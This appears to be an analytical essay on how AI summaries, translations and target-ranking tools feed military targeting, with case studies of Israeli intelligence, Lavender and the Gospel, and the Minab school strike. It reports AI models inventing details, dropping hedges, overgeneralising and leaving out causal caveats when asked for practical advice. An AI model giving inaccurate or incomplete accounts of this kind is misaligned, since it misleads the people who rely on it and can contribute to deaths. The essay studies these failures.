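AI clearly helped with questions that had short factual answers, such as how many people the attack had injured, but made no significant difference on those that required a longer argument. This is a concern for targeting, because deciding whether a building is in military use often means weighing conflicting reports. A tool that helps an analyst find the date of a photograph may not help much with that judgment.

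Participants with AI made better assessments than those without it but were no more confident in them. Both groups were less confident than the experts. This is mildly reassuring, since fluent answers might make people overconfident, but the 30-minute limit may have lowered everyone's confidence by making them feel that they had missed something.

The study doesn't show how often deepCOM's users would accept a false summary, because the researchers compared people with and without the tool rather than comparing right output with wrong output, as the clinical experiments did. They also switched on the search, summaries and highlighting together, so the gain in points can't be attributed to any one of them. Users rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5 for suitability in military analysis, but this rating doesn't show that the summaries were faithful.

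Nitzl and colleagues note that the model sometimes invents convincing information, which makes its answers hard to trust fully even when they include references. When they tried other settings for the summaries, the model added too much from its training data, so they used a version that mainly leaves out parts of sentences. This version is less likely to add information, but an analyst can still miss a fact that it leaves out.

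The soldiers could open the full text of every article. None of these experiments tested people who had to decide from a model's summary alone, as a commander might have to if only a summary of a target's file reaches the approval meeting.

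## What summaries and translations hide from the reader

A commander who receives a one-page digest of a target's file may be unable to tell that it is wrong, however carefully they read it. The reasoning behind this worry has four steps:

1. People catch an aid's mistake by comparing its output with something else, such as a gauge, an image or a document.
2. When an aid makes a recommendation, the evidence is usually still there for comparison. A radiologist who gets a wrong rating also has the mammogram.
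3. People read a summary instead of the evidence. For someone who doesn't know the language, a translation replaces the original entirely.
4. A false or incomplete summary can be as clear and coherent as a faithful one, so reading it closely doesn't help much.

If all four hold, a reader who has only the summary may have nothing to check it against. This is not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. A warning about automation bias may help officers who could open the source reports but don't bother, but it won't help those who can't open them.

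The third step is the easiest to dispute because many tools link to the source, but readers may not follow the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do. Most ChatGPT users have far less at stake than a targeting officer, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Checking also becomes harder as a summary covers more material. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that when a model's conclusion rests on thousands of data points, a person can't review them all to see whether it is wrong. A spot check can easily miss errors. If 5 percent of a model's statements are false, an analyst who checks ten at random has only a 40 percent chance of finding a false one.

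### Human summaries have the same defect

Commanders depended on summaries long before language models existed. Generals don't read raw intercepts, and few of them speak the enemy's language. An interpreter can mishear a word, and a staff officer can leave out what the commander won't want to hear. The four steps apply to their work too, so the argument can't show that models are worse than people. Readers depend on a faithful summary or translation whether a person or a model produced it, and its faithfulness has to be measured.

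In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, Caballero and Jenkins (2024) cite research in which several models summarized news articles about as well as people did, and early results for longer documents were similar. They still warn that invented content in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if it reached senior commanders.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared models' summaries of new medical research with those written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. But the experts were specialists writing for publication, and a staff officer at the end of a night shift might do worse.

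Even if a model is as faithful as an analyst on average, the two differ in other ways. A commander can ask an analyst what they left out and why. A model will answer the same question, but it has only its own summary to draw on unless the source documents are still in its input. A model used by a whole staff can also make the same mistake in every file, while different analysts tend to make different ones. But a model doesn't get tired, and a skeptical reader can have it summarize a report again in seconds.

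### Seven ways a summary can fail

The table uses invented reports about a warehouse.

| Failure | What the reports contain | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Men unloaded crates on Tuesday. | Men unloaded crates of rockets on Tuesday. |
| Omission | Trucks arrive at night. A clinic uses the ground floor. | Trucks arrive at night. |
| Lost hedge | A neighbor thinks the men may be fighters. | The men are fighters. |
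| Over-general claim | On May 3, two of the nine men carried rifles. | Men at the warehouse carry rifles. |
| Merged sources | Two reports repeat one informant's story. | Several sources confirm the story. |
| Stale fact | A militia rented the building in 2023. | A militia rents the building. |
| Emphasis set by the question | One line about an armed guard, two pages about food deliveries | Asked about military activity: An armed guard protects the site. |

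An analyst who compares each sentence of a summary with the reports can catch the rockets, the missing "may" and the wrong tense, but not the clinic or the food deliveries, because every sentence in those two summaries is true. To find what is missing, the analyst has to read the reports in full. Links from claims to their sources don't reveal omissions either.

### How often models make these mistakes

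Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They looked for three changes: replacing a limited claim with one about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In an intelligence summary, the first two would turn "two of the nine men at the warehouse carried rifles" into "the men at the warehouse carry rifles". The third would add that the warehouse should be a target.

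Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such generalization. The table shows the share for summaries of the same abstracts by some of the models, first with a simple request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
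| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made things worse for every model in the table except Claude. A targeting staff might well put such an instruction in its standard prompt and assume it helps. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. At zero, the odds of a broad generalization were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. But people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

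These percentages are not error rates, because scientists often write in the present tense and a broad claim may be true. In intelligence, however, the tense can be a reader's only clue to how old a fact is. Broad wording can also mislead people who would have understood a precise statement. Statements about a whole category with no number attached can lead readers to overgeneralize, according to *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025).

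The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test that covered more kinds of failure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organizations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International.

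The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information. Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that one outdated answer named the late Pope Francis as the current pope.

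A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the test lists wrong attribution of syndicated content among the failures. Syndicated stories come from one outlet and appear in many. If a model credits three newspapers with the same agency story, the reader seems to have three sources. The two Patriot batteries made the same mistake when they took one false track as confirmation of another.

The assistants had to find the news as well as report it, so some of these failures came from poor searching. The test is therefore better evidence of how models answer questions from a large collection of files than of how they summarize a single document. The results also varied greatly by product, so an officer could learn little about the model they use from an average across assistants. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, but in under 25 percent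 of the answers from each of the other assistants.

Assistants were already improving in 2025. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second. But Gizmodo notes that the accuracy of ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve between the rounds.

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging for intelligence work, where some sources lie, but fact-checkers had presumably already debunked many of these stories in public, and nobody will have done that for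 an informant's report.

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested how much the question affects a model's answer. He gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data did not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models noted that causation had not been shown in 92 to 100 percent of trials. When asked for practical advice about the same data, they did so in only 7 to 18 percent. When asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, they included the warning in just one of 200 answers.

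The models could recognize the problem, since a short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationship restored the warning in 71 to 100 percent of cases. An officer who asks "What should we do about this warehouse?" may therefore get fewer warnings than one who asks "What do these reports establish?", from the same model and the same reports. Okumura's scenarios were about companies adopting AI, so the size of the effect may differ for intelligence.

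Neither 2026 test measured how often a model misrepresents a document it is asked to summarize. Late-2026 models may do this far less than early-2025 models. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, so general progress in AI doesn't guarantee fewer of these errors.

### What American sourcing rules require

US intelligence agencies have rules against most of these failures. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, considering factors such as a source's access and motives, the age of its information and the chance of deliberate deception. Analysts must also explain their uncertainty, separate what the sources report from what they themselves assume or conclude, and consider alternatives. A companion, Directive 206, requires citations and descriptions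 of sources.

Directive 203 also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, so a model that swaps one for the other to vary its wording changes the assessment. The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. If a report says "The warehouse is likely a rocket store. We have low confidence in this judgment," a model that combines the two sentences breaks this rule, and one that drops the second hides how weak the evidence is.

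So a summary that follows these rules has to include each important claim's origin and age, the doubts about it and the main alternative. These details make the summary longer, and a user who asks for three bullet points will probably not get them all. Some tools keep some of them. The CIA's Osiris, which thousands of analysts used by 2024, produces annotated summaries of publicly available information, according to Caballero and Jenkins.

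The directives cover analysis that agencies distribute, but they don't obviously cover a summary that an analyst generates to get through the morning's reports, even if the analyst uses it to decide which reports to open.

### What gets lost in translation

Translation adds errors of its own, and readers who don't know the original language can't spot them. Taipei Times (2023) described this problem in asylum cases, where machine translation errors are likely to go unnoticed if the person relying on the translation speaks only one language. One cause, according to the article, is that developers have far more digitized text to train on in English than in most other languages.

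Arabic is hard to translate for several reasons. People write in standard Arabic but speak in dialects that differ from it and from each other. The script has no capital letters to mark names, and many names are also ordinary words. "Amal", for example, is a woman's name, the word for hope and the name of a Lebanese party with an armed wing. A man who says he is going to see Amal probably means a person. Military vocabulary can also be mistranslated from English into Arabic. Google Translate has rendered "mortar", the weapon, as cement mortar.

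Slang and irony depend on tone and on who is speaking. A man who says he will kill his brother for being late is annoyed, but the threat looks real in a transcript. Experts have found that software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation can also miss slang, jargon and nuance, the Associated Press notes. The Israeli army described using such methods in 2021.

### The Associated Press investigation

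The best public evidence of translation errors in targeting comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) describes an Associated Press investigation based on internal company data and interviews. By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer said the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages, then compared the results with its own targeting systems.

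The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but didn't identify which OpenAI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper can produce text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric. If an army used Whisper to listen for threats, the transcripts could include threats that nobody made.

One officer told the Associated Press about an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software translated it as the grip when people were talking about payments, and the person checking the translation initially missed the mistake. The officer, who was there by chance, noticed it. Otherwise those people might have ended up on target lists.

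The same officer described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which was attached to several people's profiles and was the only incriminating evidence in their files. The system had treated the people on it as potential militants, but they were at least 1,000 high school students taking an exam. The title was correct, but an accurate translation would not have been enough, because someone had to open the file to see what the list was.

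The Israeli military says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. It also says that AI tools make its intelligence more accurate and that analysts examine targets independently. The "payment" case shows that a human check can fail even when the checker knows the language. A person's profile lists who called whom and when, but checking what was said takes an extra step, either hearing the original audio or reading a translated transcript.

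These accounts come from a few officers, most of them anonymous. One officer described two errors in detail, and someone caught both. The same officer reported seeing actual targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the article gives no number. Outsiders can seldom trace a death to a particular error. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike on a car in Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably helped pinpoint a house, but that the mistake could have happened at any stage. The military denied using AI in the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

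Microsoft later confirmed that it had provided AI to the Israeli military but denied that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

### A model trained on intercepted Arabic

The Israeli army also built its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the army's electronic surveillance unit, Unit 8200, trained the model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. One source put the total at 100 billion words of Arabic. The Jerusalem Post adds that the material included Lebanese dialects. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

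Dialect was one reason for the project. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the intelligence officer who presented it in a public lecture, said existing models could process only standard Arabic. He was describing the models of a few years ago, and newer ones may handle dialect much better. A model trained on real phone calls should also make fewer mistakes with slang. But better average accuracy doesn't help a reader find the remaining mistakes.

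The army wants the model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could ask whether two people had ever met. Goshen conceded that such models often give answers that make no sense. A plausible but false answer about a meeting is more dangerous than an obviously nonsensical one, because the officer would have to search through both people's calls to refute it.

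Smaller models already translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew for the army. +972 Magazine reports that they let commanders in the West Bank read intercepts, and then select people for arrest, without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centers. The military has described a rule that an Arabic speaker reviews translations of intelligence used to identify a target, but this rule may not apply to arrests. If it doesn't, commanders can decide whom to arrest without a check by the people most likely to notice a mistranslated word.

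Israeli sources told the magazine that the most pressing issue in the West Bank was how many arrests the software makes possible, rather than its accuracy. Even an accurate translation of an angry remark can lead to an arrest if the army's threshold for suspicion is low.

### One phone call and four readers

An invented intercept shows how translation and summary interact. A woman in Gaza phones her brother and tells him in Arabic, "They say the *jihaz* got to Abu Khalil's house yesterday. The *shabab* will come for it on Thursday." *Jihaz* can mean a device or the clothes and household goods a bride brings to her marriage. *Shabab* means young men or "the guys", and people sometimes use it for fighters.

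Translation A is "They say the device got to Abu Khalil's house yesterday. The fighters will come for it on Thursday." Translation B is "They say the bride's things got to Abu Khalil's house yesterday. The guys will come for them on Thursday." A model then summarizes each translation twice, once to answer the question "Is there military activity at this house?" and once as a general summary that keeps the woman's hedge, "they say."

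| Translation | Summary | What its reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. Fighters will collect a device from the house on Thursday. | The house is a weapons store, and the army has until Thursday to strike it. |
| A | A caller had heard that a device was at the house and that fighters would collect it on Thursday. She did not specify the device. | The house is suspicious, but the evidence is secondhand and someone should listen to the call. |
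| B | No. The house is holding a bride's belongings. | The house is civilian. |
| B | A caller had heard that a bride's belongings were at the house and that some young men would collect them on Thursday. | The house is probably civilian and will have visitors on Thursday. |

The first reader is in the worst position. This reader sees the translator's guess stated as fact, without the words "they say", and finds nothing in the summary to suggest that anyone should listen to the call. The second reader has the same wrong translation but also a reason to doubt it, so the mistake in translation A does much more damage with the short summary.

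Translation B could also be wrong, because armed groups use code words and a wedding would be a good cover for moving a weapon. Someone who read only the short summary of B would have no reason to suspect this. A careful human translator would add a note that *jihaz* has two meanings, and software could do the same, but the note would help the reader only if the summary kept it.

### Four stages at 95 percent

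Suppose that software transcribes a call, a second program translates the transcript, a language model summarizes the translation, and another model condenses several summaries into a digest for the commander. If each stage keeps a decisive detail 95 percent of the time, the chance that the detail reaches the commander is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Nineteen out of 100 digests would lack the detail. If a decision depends on three such details, all three would survive in only 54 percent of digests. For a single detail to reach 95 percent of digests, each stage would need to keep it 98.7 percent of the time.

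The calculation assumes that a detail that survives one stage has the same chance of surviving the next. Prominent facts, such as an address, probably survive more often. Small qualifications such as "they say", which are often the words that should make a reader hesitate, probably survive less often. If they had an 80 percent chance at each stage, they would reach the commander only 41 percent of the time.

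If the translation lost the detail, an officer who compares the digest with the summary will find that they agree. The officer would have to check the audio, or at least the transcript, to discover the loss.

### The triage trap

Software can also hide an entire report or target. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is named for workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows the commander only one target to approve or reject.

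Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A person in a simple disguise left by a side exit with their head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted more confident matches from other cameras. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognized the person's uneven walk. A commander reading a summary may have no such reason to look and no footage to check.

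The example also shows how an enemy could exploit the filter. An enemy who learns how the software ranks information can supply decoys that it will rank highly and hide real activity in what it ignores. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces.

Some filtering is unavoidable, because Central Command's database holds thousands of possible targets and no commander could weigh them all. Human staffs have always decided what commanders see, sometimes badly. Talbert doesn't want to abolish filtering, and accepts that missile defense may leave no time for deliberation. Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision.

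For summaries, such a rule could require a line on the best evidence against the main conclusion. The officer deciding about the warehouse would then have read about the clinic. However, a model can satisfy the rule with a weak objection, and Talbert warns that safeguards can turn into ritual under pressure.

The line between the triage trap and automation bias is also less clear than Talbert suggests. Suppose software ranks 1,000 reports and an officer reads the top 50. The officer is complacent if the other 950 are one click away and they never sample them, but even a diligent officer falls into the triage trap if the screen doesn't show that those reports exist. Talbert counts the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias because people could see the alternatives, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no contrary evidence to look at.

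## The Gaza target lists and the Minab school strike

Critics have blamed automation bias for civilian deaths in Gaza and for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In both wars, software proposed targets quickly and people approved them. But unbiased staff can also approve a bad target if their database is wrong or their orders allow it. Automation bias explains an approval only if staff had contrary evidence available and relied on the software anyway.

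### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Lavender learned from data on known militants and looked for people with similar traits, such as sharing a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

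A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that such software produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war. Before that, the army found about 50 a year in Gaza. No public evidence suggests that either system relied on a language model to pick targets.

According to +972's sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

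At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would find a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman. It would miss the other mistakes the sources described, such as marking police and civil defense workers whose communications resembled a militant's, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

A 10 percent error rate implies that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but that figure is uncertain. One source said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, who were presumably more likely to have been marked by mistake.

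The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target. The two sides disagree more about how targets were checked than about the software. A database that combines sources can easily produce a ranked list, but 20 seconds is hardly enough for an independent examination. The military may well have had this rule while officers under pressure did not follow it.

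### How many deaths commanders accepted

If the officers' account is right, their behavior resembles automation bias, because they could have opened the underlying intelligence and usually didn't. But they were following a procedure that commanders had approved after estimating the error rate. Commanders who continue despite knowing that about one name in ten is wrong have decided that checking isn't worth the time. Training officers to be more skeptical would not have changed that decision.

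Later reporting focused more on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. +972's sources had already said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation described an order from October 7, 2023, that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The limits had usually been much lower in earlier wars in Gaza.

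If the army carries out 100 strikes on people from a list that is 90 percent accurate, ten of the targets are the wrong people. If the strikes also kill more than 0.1 bystanders each on average, more bystanders die than misidentified targets. At the permitted maximum of 20 bystanders per strike, up to 2,000 could die. The real average is unknown, but it was very probably above 0.1, because +972's sources said the army often struck suspects at home with their families. Even perfect identity checks would not have prevented most of the bystander deaths.

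The software still mattered, because permission to strike thousands of junior militants has little effect if nobody can find them, and Lavender supplied the names. But the Gaza evidence is mainly about what an army chose to do with a list it knew was flawed, and only partly about officers who trusted the list too much.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Commanders in Gaza had an estimate of their list's error rate. In Minab, by contrast, there is no sign that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school. The main events were:

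- **2013 to 2017:** Builders separated the school from an Iranian naval base next door. A visual investigation by The New York Times dated the fence to between 2013 and 2016. The building got three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.
- **2019:** An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
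- **Before the war:** Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- **February 28, 2026:** American and Israeli strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A teacher who survived put the first missile at about 11:16.

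Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156. Early reports gave totals as high as 175. The school had begun sending children home when the war started, but many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

### The unpublished inquiry

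The Pentagon has not published its findings. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). A US official told CNN that the delay was due to further investigation, which was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

Analysts had also completed only two of the three usual stages of damage assessment. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. The US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's other sources said the investigation did not rule out the third stage, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders still striking Iran could have used that material to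 avoid similar mistakes.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarizes that story. O'Connor noted that the report was still unreleased in late November. Explanations of the strike therefore come mostly from anonymous officials, who may want to protect themselves, their agency or a supplier.

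### Old data

Nobody disputes that the Defense Intelligence Agency's database wrongly labeled the school as a military target. Central Command's officers used that entry to create the coordinates. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The same thing has happened without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens.

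But old data doesn't fully explain Minab. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If both are right, even the old imagery should have shown a school, and someone either did not look at it closely or did not recognize the school.

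### Staff cuts, pace and a check that may not have happened

Bloomberg reported in September that Hegseth's orders had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg cited officials involved in the internal review, but this account relies on a summary by Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration. A former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of such changes, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

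A larger team might have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told reporters that the office had discussed updating the no-strike list (Daily Herald). But the center already had a core staff of 30 in April 2023, and the school was still in the target database almost three years later. The center's staff may have had no reason to examine Minab until someone planned a strike there, and by then most of the experts were gone.

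Speed is a weaker excuse here than it would be for a mobile launcher, because the base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Fifty analysts could recheck 1,000 fixed targets in 20 hours if each target took an hour. This estimate is rough, since the analysts had other work and the full database was larger, but an army that chooses when to start a war can usually find 20 hours beforehand. Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault in late February left staff much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars, so the shortage of time was at least partly a choice.

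Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

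### Did staff rely too much on Maven?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause of the school strike. A week later, Semafor's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because searching the internet or comparing images more closely could have revealed the school.

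According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for the Pentagon's computer vision software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. On this account, the software could have helped, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

Bloomberg's later account was less favorable to the software. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't.

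These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Automation bias is a human mistake, so Semafor's claim that people were at fault is compatible with the claim that they relied too much on Maven. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but that doesn't rule out over-reliance either. Bloomberg's account is somewhat more credible because it is more specific and came after investigators had interviewed the people involved. But "some personnel" could mean a few people or many, and the investigators listed over-reliance as one of several causes.

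Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This statement may be a good defense of the company, but it strengthens the case for automation bias. If Maven was never designed to find stale intelligence, the staff who waited for it to do so were relying on it for a check it did not perform. Palantir added that check after the strike.

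Maven could also have made the old label look better supported than it was. An officer who sees the label in the database and then sees the site among Maven's recommendations may count two reasons to strike, even though Maven has only repeated the database. This would repeat the Patriot batteries' mistake, with a database entry in place of a radar track. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that software "laundered" the old error by giving it a false air of analytical confidence.

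### What would make Minab an omission error

The failure to notice the school counts as an omission error, the kind caused by a missing alert, only if four things are true:

| Fact needed | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff expected the software to warn them about doubtful intelligence. | Bloomberg's sources said that some at Central Command did. |
| The software gave no warning about the school. | Bloomberg's sources said Maven did not flag it. CNN's sources described alerts in another part of the process. |
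| Staff could have found the contrary evidence. | Satellite images showed a school, and it had a public presence online. The 2019 note was probably out of reach. |
| Staff would have checked if they had not been relying on the software. | Nothing public shows this. |

The second row is the most puzzling. According to The New Arab, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts, and officials ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence. If an alert appeared on the school's entry and someone dismissed it, the strike was not an omission error and would look more like the alert fatigue seen in hospitals, or a deliberate gamble. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in one program and the officers who expected a warning used another. An officer who opened the site in Maven may never have seen an alert that a colleague had dismissed earlier.

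The inquiry could settle this with records the military presumably has, such as logs of which alerts appeared and who closed them. Interviews could help with the fourth row, although people may not reliably remember what they checked. It would be more convincing to compare how often the same staff rechecked targets with and without a Maven recommendation. If they rechecked the targets without one more often, reliance on Maven would be the likely reason.

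Accepting Maven's recommendation could also have been a commission error. The two errors can occur together, as when an officer accepts the recommendation and takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence is current.

On the present evidence, over-reliance on Maven probably contributed to the strike, but it would not have been enough without the wrong label. An attentive reviewer with a current image could have corrected the label. So could a link between the analyst's tool and the database in 2019, which would have worked even if every officer at Central Command had trusted Maven completely.

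### No known role for a language-model summary

No public evidence shows that a summary written by a language model caused the Minab strike. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarized documents for Maven, but doesn't connect any such summary to the school. The Decoder's statement that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day goes further than the better-sourced account in The New York Times.

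A summary could still have played a part. If an officer asked for a summary of the site's file, even a faithful one would have described the building as a military facility, because the file listed it as one. It could not have included the 2019 note unless the model had access to the separate tool. The model might have made matters worse by leaving out the date of the imagery, or helped by putting that date in the first line. To find out whether a summary played a part, the inquiry would need to recover any that staff read.

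### A mistake or a crime

How much the officers knew also matters legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that using intelligence this old shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security's analysis reached a similar conclusion, but argued that the strike probably was not a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. A war crime under the statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

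In September, UN-commissioned experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). They said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider their report credible.

Just Security published its analysis before news of the ignored warnings came out. According to The New Arab, those warnings were about old intelligence in general, so someone could have heard them without knowing that a particular building was full of children. Still, someone who dismisses a warning to save time can't easily blame an unconscious habit of trusting the machine.

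### Maven's early years in Somalia

Minab is a single strike, so it can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study, looked for a pattern in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. It compared the two years before with the two years after. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from them.

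| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

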